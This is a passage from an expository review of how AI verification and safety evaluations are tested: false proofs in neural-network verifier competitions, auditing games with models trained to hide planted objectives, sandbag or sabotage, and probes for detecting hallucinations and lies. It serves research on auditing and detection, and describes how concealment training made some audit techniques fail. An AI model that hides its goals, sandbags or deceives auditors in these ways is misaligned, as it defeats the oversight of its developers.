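In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported that it had proven every instance in a benchmark of small vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team later showed that the results were unsound. According to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, Marabou had passed the problems to a commercial optimiser, Gurobi, which could report that no counterexample existed when one was expected. The benchmark was poorly suited to catching this because its creators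 had removed the instances in which an attack could find a counterexample, to leave only the difficult ones.

### Hidden counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to catch false proofs without relying on a second verifier. They trained networks to contain known counterexamples that the usual attacks would miss. They hid the counterexamples because most verifiers run a quick attack first, and if it succeeds, the verifier never reaches the code that could produce a false proof.

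The main attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point in the region and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most reduces h(x), without leaving the region. To defeat it, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They generated random inputs with random labels, 20 for each network. For ten of these they also chose a nearby point, close to the edge of the allowed region, as the future counterexample.
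2. They trained the network to misclassify the chosen points, but only narrowly. The training stopped pushing once the wrong class led by 0.01, because a larger lead would have made the counterexample easier to find.
3. At the same time, they attacked the network and trained it to classify the attacked inputs correctly. Fixing one weak spot tended to reopen others, so they kept training on the attacks from the last 300 rounds.
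4. They then attacked the finished network much harder, with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each, and also with a combination of other attacks. They kept only the counterexamples that survived.

This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, each in a tiny pocket of misclassified inputs. In one network the researchers examined, the input region extended 0.5 in each direction, but the counterexamples were on average only 0.00026 away from correctly classified inputs.

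Any verifier that declares one of these 206 instances proven is wrong, and three established verifiers did so. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all nine instances when they split on neurons. The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 of 30 instances across three other networks.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT were wrong for the same reason. Both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which mishandled average pooling, an operation that slides a window over the data and averages the numbers inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. In these networks it didn't, and the library gave no warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The case shows why agreement between tools can be weak evidence, since two verifiers that share a library can share its mistakes.

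PyRAT produced no false proofs, but it proved only 25% of the ordinary instances for the networks with one convolutional layer, while α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons, proved 45%. A soundness test should also count correct proofs, because a verifier that never declares anything proven would be sound but useless.

SoundnessBench became part of the competition in 2025 after the α,β-CROWN team, which overlaps with the group that created the benchmark, proposed it. That version gave developers more information than the original had, because every instance contained a counterexample, with no ordinary instances mixed in. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in all 50 instances, although it had missed most counterexamples in the earlier experiments. Its developers may have improved its search in general or only for this kind of pocket, and the score doesn't show which.

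### Problems with answers known in advance

Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, tests both whether verifiers miss counterexamples that exist and whether they report ones that don't. Its creator took 100 logical formulas, each with up to 100 true-or-false variables. Half of the formulas can be made true by some assignment of the variables, and half cannot. He translated each formula into a network whose first output reaches 1 exactly when the inputs make the formula true. A second output rules out inputs between 0 and 1, which stand for neither true nor false. A counterexample therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so the creator knew the correct answer for each network before any verifier ran.

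In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA got all 100 problems right. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but only 9 of the 50 proofs. SobolBox found 10 counterexamples and gave 33 wrong answers, for a total of −4,850 points. The organisers count a negative total as zero, so once a tool has lost all its points on a benchmark, further mistakes there don't lower its score.

A tool can get a perfect result on SAT ReLU and still be unsound. On SoundnessBench the same year, CORA reported proofs for 18 of the 50 instances and NeuralSAT for 12, although all 50 had counterexamples. Known answers reveal only the kinds of error that a benchmark happens to trigger, and the same limit applies to tests on language models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw.

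### When a counterexample fails to replay

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but in 2025 the organisers found that the same input could give slightly different outputs on different hardware, because computers round differently. An input that broke the condition on a team's machine sometimes satisfied it on the organisers'.

The organisers therefore scored the competition twice. The strict version accepts a counterexample only if it breaks the condition when they run it. The tolerant version also accepts one that misses by up to one millionth. The official ranking uses the strict version.

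| Tool | Answers counted as wrong, strict | Answers counted as wrong, tolerant | Score, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1360.1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1218.5 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 954.6 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 740.8 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 697.3 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 529.0 |

With the tolerance, nnenum overtakes NNV for fifth place. The change comes from CIFAR100, a benchmark of image classifiers. Under the strict check, NNV had 190 proofs out of 200 and the top score, well ahead of α,β-CROWN. The tolerant check counted 19 of those proofs as wrong, which reduced NNV's score on the benchmark from 100 to 0. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain its unusually high number of claimed proofs.

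The effect on safeNLP was even larger. SobolBox gave 1,031 answers, of which 2% were wrong under the strict check and 39% under the tolerant check. Guessing gains points overall when fewer than one answer in 16 is wrong, so SobolBox scored 64.4 out of 100 under the strict check and zero under the tolerant one. SobolBox samples the network, and its developer describes its "holds" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. A user who saw only the strict score could easily have mistaken those verdicts for proofs.

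A strict check can reject a real counterexample because of rounding, which leaves a false proof unpenalised, while a tolerant check can accept a false counterexample and penalise a tool for a correct proof. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues adopted a compromise in which the input must lie exactly within the stated region and the organisers run it with fixed software. If the output misses the condition by at most 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still earns its points, but the counterexample can't count against a tool that reported a proof. This protects correct proofs from rounding errors, but two contradictory answers can both earn points, and a false proof goes unpenalised if the only known counterexamples fall within that margin.

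### Proofs that a separate program can check

A better remedy would be for a verifier to output a proof with its verdict. For the two-neuron network, a two-line proof could split the region at x = 0 and show that y is at most 1 on each half. A separate program can confirm that the halves cover the region and redo the arithmetic. These checks don't depend on how the verifier found the split, so the program can be much simpler than the verifier and is less likely to contain a serious bug.

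Some verifiers already produce such proofs. Zhou and colleagues point out that this works only for verifiers somebody has adapted, so it doesn't help test the many others. Kaulen and colleagues list requiring proofs from every tool in the competition as a long-term goal. That would largely settle whether an individual verdict is right, and a shared bug like the one in auto_LiRPA would produce a proof that fails the check.

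A proof checker wouldn't show which verifier to use, because a tool that proves one easy condition and times out on everything else would have a perfect record with it. A buyer would still need to know how many instances each tool can solve, on which kinds of network, how much computation that takes, and how long the proofs take to check. The checkers need testing too, and a similar competition for ordinary computer programs already does this. Its report, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026), covers both verifiers and validators, which check the verifiers' evidence.

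### What the ranking leaves out

The participants have a lot of influence over what the competition measures. They propose many of the benchmarks, and a benchmark enters the main track if at least half of them vote for it. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team had proposed four of the 16, one of them with outside collaborators. α,β-CROWN beat NeuralSAT by 136.7 points. Without those four benchmarks, it would still have won, but by 21.0 points. The team may have proposed harder problems, since both tools scored close to 100 on nearly all the others. But the size of the lead depended as much on the choice of benchmarks as on the tools.

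Developers also have time to adapt their tools to the benchmarks. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) planned a month between the vote on benchmarks and the deadline for tools. Because developers can do this, König tested eight verifiers with their default settings, as an ordinary user would run them, on 79 image classifiers. At least one of three GPU-based tools solved 2,308 of 2,500 instances from ReLU networks that recognise handwritten digits, but only 948 were solved by all three. The tools often succeeded on different instances, and König found the same pattern in the results of the 2022 competition. A single ranking doesn't show that someone who needs a particular network verified may do better to try several tools than to rely on the winner.

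The networks are also small. Those in the 2025 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and the two in the vision transformer benchmark had fewer than 80,000 each. Even the smallest language model in Fort's test of vulnerability finders uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time. A good result at VNN-COMP is evidence that a tool can verify a collision-avoidance network or a small image classifier, but it gives little reason to expect a proof about a frontier language model.

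Finally, a proof covers only the condition that was specified. The safeNLP benchmark concerns chatbots, for instance whether a system recognises when a user asks if it is a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies the list. For each sentence, the benchmark defines the smallest box that contains the lists for a set of generated rewordings. A verifier can prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. If a user's wording falls outside the box, the proof doesn't apply, however many verifiers reach the same result.

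## Auditing tools tested on models with planted flaws

Investigators in an alignment audit look for problems that nobody has specified, whereas a verifier needs a stated condition. They question a language model, and sometimes inspect its activations or training data, to find out whether it has tendencies its developer didn't intend. In an ordinary audit, investigators who find nothing don't know whether the model is fine or they missed a flaw.

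In an auditing game, researchers train a particular behaviour into a model so that they know the correct answer in advance, much as others hid counterexamples in networks to test verifiers. They usually also train the model to deny the behaviour. Investigators who haven't been told about the behaviour then examine the model with a set of tools, and they succeed if they identify it. Running the same game with and without a tool shows whether the tool helps.

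### A hidden objective and four human teams

Much of the later work builds on a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The model's planted objective was to please reward models, the automatic graders that developers use when training chatbots. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the original researchers planted it:

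1. They trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations or needless decimal places.
2. They trained it to exploit these biases in its answers, but held a few back to test whether it had learned the general objective.
3. They trained it to hide the objective when questioned.

Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. This shows that an audit can uncover a hidden goal, but four results are too few to show which tools made the difference. Teams differ in skill as well as in tools, so we can't attribute one team's failure to the tools it lacked. A team also can't repeat the audit with different tools once it knows the answer.

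The replication planted the same objective in a different base model, with somewhat different training, and two of the original techniques stopped working. One has the model write the user's next message, and the other has it continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour. In the original game, these produced information about the reward-model biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. In the replication, both rates fell to nearly zero once the researchers had trained the model to conceal its objective. An auditor who had chosen tools based on results from the first model would have been poorly equipped to audit the second.

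### Automated investigators

Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent, a language model that plans its own questions and uses tools. The agent can play the hidden-objective game many times without remembering the answer, and it solved the game in 13% of runs. The rate rose to 42% in a much larger search, in which Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings.

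Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. But it had only one such game and used it both to develop and to test the agent, which it acknowledges may make the results unrepresentative. The game also favoured searching the training data, because some documents more or less state the hidden objective, so an auditor who finds one has most of the answer.

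### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench* to compare tools on many models. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, making 56 models. The behaviours include flattery, invented citations, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

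The versions combine two ways of planting a behaviour with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. The researchers trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained every model on answers that don't reveal the behaviour, and used a stricter method for half of them that also penalises confessions.

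The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In every configuration it could chat with the target model and set the target's general instructions. The no-tool baseline had nothing else, and each of the other twelve configurations added one tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator had to submit ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each configuration had 16 runs on each of the 56 target models, or 896 runs per configuration.

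| Addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, prompts written by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, prompts written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

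In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an automated auditor that tests a model in many scenarios. AuditBench gave the investigator summaries of 50 earlier conversations between Petri and the target.

The investigator scores 34.5% with prefilling but does as well with chat alone, so prefilling added nothing until a helper model wrote large batches of varied prompts for it. Without the chat-only baseline, 34.5% might look like a modest success.

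Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit on any of the four kinds of model, though they helped in particular cases. On one version of the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15. The SAE helped on this model, but comparing it with the other tools shows that it was a poor choice.

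### A good clue and a small gain

Developers often test an auditing tool by itself because full investigations are expensive. Sheshadri and colleagues did this while building their tools. In one test, a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether a tool's output pointed to it. Several tools that did well in such tests barely helped the investigating agent or made it less successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

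A tool can often show investigators the right clue but barely raise their success rate. Suppose investigators carry out 200 audits without a tool and 200 on the same models with one. The tool shows the right clue in 60% of the audits that use it, but the success rate rises only from 40% to 43%.

| | Audits | Solved without the tool | Solved with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool shows the right clue | 120 | 60 | 74 |
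| Tool doesn't show the right clue | 80 | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 200 | 80 | 86 |

The investigators would have solved half of the 120 audits without the tool, because its clues tend to concern flaws that are easy to find by chatting with the model. In the other 60, they recognise what the clue means only 14 times. Where the tool shows no useful clue, they follow false leads from its output and miss 8 flaws that they would otherwise have found. The net gain is 14 − 8 = 6 audits.

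With the tool, investigators solved 62% of the audits in which the clue appeared and 15% of the others. Without the tool, they solved 50% and 25% of the same two groups. Much of the clue's apparent effect therefore comes from how easy the flaws were, and only the audits without the tool show this.

Even the gain of three percentage points may be due to chance. With 200 separate audits on each side, a gap of nearly ten points would still be within the usual margin of error. The researchers would need about 2,000 audits on each side to establish a gap of three points.

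AuditBench provides real examples of each way in which a clue can be wasted:

- The investigator may not use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, it never tried it.
- The tool may distract it. Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone. They found the model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 without Petri. Steering towards honesty made models confess to faults they didn't have.
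- It may misread the clue. Petri's summaries of one model plainly described enthusiasm that grew during each conversation, but investigators took this for flattery.

A judge who already knows the flaw doesn't face these difficulties. If the judge knows that a model cheats on coding tests, it is fairly easy to see that a feature about programming contests fits. It is much harder for an auditor to work out the cheating from that feature. A test of the tool alone can therefore help a developer discard a version that shows nothing relevant, but it can't show that an auditor will do better with the tool.

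The gap also depends on the investigator. A stronger model or an experienced person might make better use of an SAE, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that a helper model may matter less as agents improve. In AuditBench, most of these tools did little for Claude Haiku 4.5, which does not show that they are useless.

The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models. This should have given the tools an advantage, so it can't explain why so many of them failed to beat plain chat.

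### Models without a planted flaw

Every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, and an investigator succeeds if one of its ten guesses is correct, so an investigator that suspects everything can score well. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know the investigator's false-positive rate, which AuditBench doesn't measure.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a team could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do during a test. One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three harmless ones that did not, and gave some of the five odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives. Another team had to tell them apart. At first it could study transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, and it classified one of the five correctly and flagged all three harmless models as sandbagging. When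 it could also train the models further, it classified two correctly.

Labeling every model a sandbagger would also have been correct for two models, and labeling every model harmless would have been correct for three. The extra access helped the team find a sandbagger it had missed. But the team also spent 80 more hours on models it had already studied, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new tools alone.

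In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified three models that Anthropic's researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The result is encouraging for Anthropic's audits, but the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour, so it provides little evidence about whether the audits would catch a model that conceals its aims. The test also included only two harmless models, and an auditor that wrongly flags 30% of such models would have a 49% chance of flagging neither.

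### Whether the tools would find natural flaws

The usual training methods may make a planted flaw unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 models before and after training on a narrow subject. They fed 10,000 unrelated texts to both versions of each model and, for each of the first five token positions, calculated

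δ = mean(activation after training − activation before training).

δ revealed the subject of the training even though the texts had nothing to do with it. When the researchers added a multiple of δ to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking, the model answered a request for a joke with text about a method of baking cakes. An agent that had this information and could ask a few questions identified the broad subject of training for 91% of the models. The best agent without this information did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. But ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. A tool that relies on such traces could therefore do very well on planted flaws and fail on one that emerged from a developer's normal training.

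A similar effect may explain part of AuditBench's ranking. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Since its overall rate was 58.0%, it must have averaged about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about its own flaw may reproduce them when it continues a text. A real developer's model that developed a flaw by accident would have no such documents to reproduce.

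Training can also leave accidental traces. Sheshadri and colleagues found that about 11% of the examples in their stricter concealment training contained a user's message in place of the model's answer. The affected models sometimes finished an answer and then invented the user's reply. A tool could have used this behaviour to recognise many of the models with planted flaws without identifying the flaws. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments.

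A tool's average score also depends on which behaviours the benchmark's designers chose to plant. The version of Petri in AuditBench came with scenarios that mostly give a model opportunities for serious sabotage, but the planted behaviours include flattery and becoming increasingly peppy. This mismatch partly explains why Petri scored below the no-tool baseline. Petri might have ranked much higher if all 14 planted behaviours had been forms of sabotage. Buyers should therefore look at the results for the behaviours that worry them, not just the average.

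Planted flaws may be harder to detect than flaws that arise by accident. Taylor and colleagues point out that this may be true of their models, which they trained directly to sandbag. A model that instead decides to sandbag by reasoning about it might reveal the decision in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to resist the auditors.

### The designers' replies

The designers acknowledge most of these problems. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of planted model best resembles a future system, so they recommend testing tools on several kinds. Their results support this advice. On models trained on conversations and with the stricter concealment method, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The same tools would have looked much better on a benchmark made only of the easier models.

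Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data. With equal amounts of unrelated and original text, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the broad subject. But some models then learned the planted facts less firmly, so a more realistic test model may also have a weaker flaw.

Sam Marks, who worked on the original game, argues in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that researchers should judge an auditing tool by how much it raises an agent's success rate on a standard set of games. One reader objected that important scientific advances bring new concepts, which existing measures can't capture. Marks replied that a good way to validate an insight is to solve a problem that nobody else can. His standard is sensible for a tool offered for use in audits, whether or not it suits a whole science. By that standard, *Uncovering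 Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) is only a first step. It reports that a small amount of further training can bring out planted behaviours even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers them, but it leaves the comparison with other auditing methods to future work.

Marks also sees a huge risk of developing methods that work only on planted flaws. He defends planting flaws because it lets researchers measure recall, which they can't do on an ordinary model. As a partial remedy, he suggests testing auditors on released models whose faults later became known, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users.

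Such a test would use a natural flaw, but only one that somebody had already found. A recent investigator model's training data may also include descriptions of GPT-4o's flattery, so the model could name the flaw without any evidence from the audit. Running the investigator without the new tool would also help with this problem, because prior knowledge would raise its score in both conditions.

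## Lie and hallucination detectors: when the labels are in doubt

A hallucination detector flags answers in which a language model states something false or invented, and a lie detector flags statements that the model itself believes to be false. Researchers score both against labelled answers. When they plant a flaw in a model, they know what an auditor should find, but with hallucinations and lies they usually have to work out the right answers afterwards. If a label is wrong, they count a correct verdict as an error, and vice versa.

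Random label errors pull every detector's score towards chance but usually leave the ranking unchanged. Systematic errors are more harmful, because a detector that picks up the same pattern is marked correct when it repeats them. Several detectors may do this at once, and even a comparison that treats them all equally will then overstate what they can do.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is a well-known hallucination detector that needs no labels to run. A model that knows an answer should keep repeating it, while a model that is making one up will probably say something different each time. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the calculation:

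1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, according to a second model trained to judge this.
3. Find the share p of answers in each group and calculate H = −Σ p log p.

Suppose a model says ten times in which year a bridge opened. Six answers mean 1932, three mean 1933 and one means 1937. Then

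H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90.

Ten answers that all meant 1932 would give an entropy of 0, and ten different years would give ln 10, or 2.30. If the answers were not grouped by meaning, ten different wordings of one correct answer, such as "1932" and "It opened in 1932", would also score 2.30.

The method can't detect a false answer that the model gives every time, because the entropy is then zero. It also takes a lot of compute, as *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces this by training a linear probe to estimate the entropy from the model's activations.

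### Labels based on shared words

To find out whether high-entropy answers are more often wrong, researchers have to label thousands of answers. Many have done this with ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and a reference answer share in the same order. If that sequence has m words, the answer has n and the reference has r, the score is 2m / (n + r). Researchers commonly label an answer a hallucination if it scores below 0.3.

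If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", the score is 2 / (6 + 1) = 0.29, so the correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "Charles Darwin" and the model answers "Charles Dickens", the score is 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5, so the wrong answer counts as correct.

With a one-word reference, every correct answer of six or more words fails the overlap test, so the labels partly depend on length. In an invented test of 200 answers to such questions, 100 are right and 100 are wrong, and half of each group are long. The wrong answers share no words with the references. A rule that flags long answers does no better than chance at finding the wrong ones. But the 50 long correct answers are also labelled hallucinations, so the rule appears to catch 100 of 150 hallucinations without flagging any answer labelled correct.

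| Detector | AUROC, true labels | AUROC, overlap labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flags exactly the wrong answers | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Flags every long answer | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Under the overlap labels, each detector flags 100 of the 150 answers labeled as hallucinations with no false alarms, so the worthless rule scores the same as the perfect one.

Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, found a milder version of this in real data. They used answers from two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to three sets of factual questions. Three people judged whether each of 200 Mistral answers was correct. The raters judged only 40% of the answers that ROUGE flagged as hallucinations to be wrong, compared with 74% of those flagged by a language model, GPT-4o mini. Both methods flagged 96% of the answers that the raters judged wrong.

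The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both look less reliable in this sample than they would on ordinary answers. Across the full datasets, the judge agreed with 63% of ROUGE's hallucination labels for Mistral's answers and 73% for Llama's.

Janiak and colleagues then scored six detectors with both kinds of label. The table shows Mistral's results on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google.

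| Detector | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Every score fell, and semantic entropy moved from fourth place to first. The two former leaders, eRank and Eigenscore, both measure patterns in the model's activations. On Mistral, their scores correlated with answer length at 0.80 and 0.89, so length probably explains much of their success under ROUGE.

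Perplexity's score fell the most. The paper's summary reports the fall as 45.9%, but that figure divides the fall by the new score. Relative to the old score, the fall is 31%. On Llama, three of the six detectors had higher average scores with the judge's labels than with ROUGE's.

### Answer length as a baseline

If elaborate detectors mostly respond to length, a rule that only measures length should do about as well. Janiak and colleagues tested three such rules with the judge's labels, after showing the models five sample answers to standardise the format. These are the average AUROCs over the three datasets for some of the methods:

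| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| eRank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length of ten answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

The paper claims that length rules rival or exceed detectors like semantic entropy. The length rules do rival semantic entropy, but it had the best average of the methods in the table on both models. The average-length rule beat it by 0.007 on one of the six combinations of model and dataset, and tied it on another. Eigenscore and eRank look harder to justify, since measuring the length of one answer did about as well on Mistral.

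The judge's labels may still favour length-based detection, because refusals are labelled as hallucinations and a polite refusal is likely to be longer than a one-word answer. The researchers acknowledge that the judge has biases, so 0.732 is a better estimate for semantic entropy than the ROUGE figure, but not a final one.

### Benchmarks that give the label away

Correct labels can still produce misleading scores if the wording of the test cases reveals them. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, four of which supply ready-made correct and hallucinated answers instead of letting the model write its own. On one of these four, HaluEval, a control that only compared the wording of the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. The control needs the reference answer, so it could not be used as a detector, but its score shows how strongly the wording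 reveals the label. The paper's own detector, a probe called DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same questions.

On HaluBench, where models answer freely, DRIFT and a probe published in 2023 both scored 0.91 on the main test model. The wording control scored 0.77, so this dataset also contains clues, although elsewhere the paper describes the control as no better than chance on it. The paper also states that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, where models answer from supplied documents, but its results table lists one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39. It consistently reports that both leading probes scored about 0.47 on RAGTruth, slightly below chance.

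Better detectors will still need good labels. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that reliable detection requires training on examples explicitly marked as wrong. The two probes that did best on HaluBench were trained on labelled examples. Faulty labels would make such a detector less accurate, and testing it against labels with the same faults would not reveal the problem.

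### A probe for lies

Anyone who knows the facts can label a hallucination, but labelling a lie also requires knowing what the model believed. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues nevertheless reported strong results in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They used a linear probe, the same kind of classifier that outperformed sparse autoencoders on harmful requests, and trained it on pairs of examples in which a prompt told the model either to be honest or to deceive. The probe gives each token of an answer a suspicion score and averages the scores. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, it caught at least 96% of deceptive ones.

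In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at AISI and could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The threshold should have been the score that 1% of whole answers exceed, but the code set it from individual token scores pooled across all the answers. When they corrected this, recall on a role-playing dataset fell to 73.2%. The corrected figure still accounts for false alarms only on ordinary chat, where a model has little reason to lie, so it doesn't show how often the probe would flag an honest answer to an awkward question.

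Cooney and colleagues also built a new test, Varied Deception, from about 5,000 answers to trivia questions. Half the answers followed one of 64 prompts that encourage lying, and half followed one of 64 that encourage honesty. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. On two Qwen models, the probe's median AUROC was 0.91.

They compared the probe with a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that read the text without the prompt telling the model to lie or be honest. The judge also read any reasoning the model had written out before answering. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so guessing would score about 0.5.

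| Model | Probe | Judge reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The judge beat the probe on 28 of 32 models. The four exceptions were Llama 3.3 and three older Gemma models, none of which normally writes out its reasoning before answering. With only the answer to read, the judge did little better than guess, so on these models the probe got information from the activations that the judge couldn't get from the text. On models that do write out their reasoning, reading it works better, even though the researchers had tuned the probe's settings on similar data and had chosen the judge's threshold without tuning.

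Here too, a detector with a high AUROC can perform poorly in use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. The agents ran on Google's Gemini, while the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe therefore had no access to Gemini's internal state and could detect only what was in the text. The natural baseline for such a probe is a classifier that reads the transcript directly.

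### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on a wider range of lies, including lies models tell because of a prompt and lies they learned through further training. In one setting, a model gives a wrong answer to a question about dangerous science that it had answered correctly in harmless contexts. In another, researchers trained models to assume the user has a particular gender and to deny knowing the user's gender. In a third, they trained models to do worse on yes-or-no questions when the prompt contains certain kinds of phrases.

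Cooney and colleagues report that the probe's balanced accuracy was close to guessing in many of these settings. The same was true of an older detector, which asks the model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and looks for a pattern in its answers. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) adds that the detectors failed particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. A probe would be most valuable in those cases, because a judge that reads only the text can't detect the lie.

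Some of the detectors' apparent failures may come from wrong labels. When Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the Llama answers in the dangerous-science setting, it disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. One likely reason is that the questions come from WMDP, whose answer key appears to be wrong or ambiguous for about a third of them. A model that contradicts a wrong key may be telling the truth. If the checking model was always right, a perfect lie detector would agree with only 66% of the "lie" labels and 87% of the "honest" ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This many label errors would make a good detector look mediocre, but they wouldn't by themselves reduce its score to 0.5.

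The trained models also may not have held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Cooney and colleagues tested the version trained to believe that the user is male on new tasks where gender mattered, such as translating into a language with gendered grammar. It assumed the user was male 49% of the time. If a model has only learned to deny knowing the user's gender, its denial may not be a lie, and a detector that doesn't flag it may be correct.

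### What a label of deception requires

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that doubts of this kind affect nearly all the available test data. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai co-wrote the 2025 probe study. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. To label an example, a researcher must know what the model believes and intends. They identify three obstacles to knowing this.

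A model's misleading behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators, but it doesn't plan to, as a bluffing poker player does. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may likewise have learned to respond to the name, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. To distinguish a reflex from a plan, researchers need further experiments that change what the model has reason to believe and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

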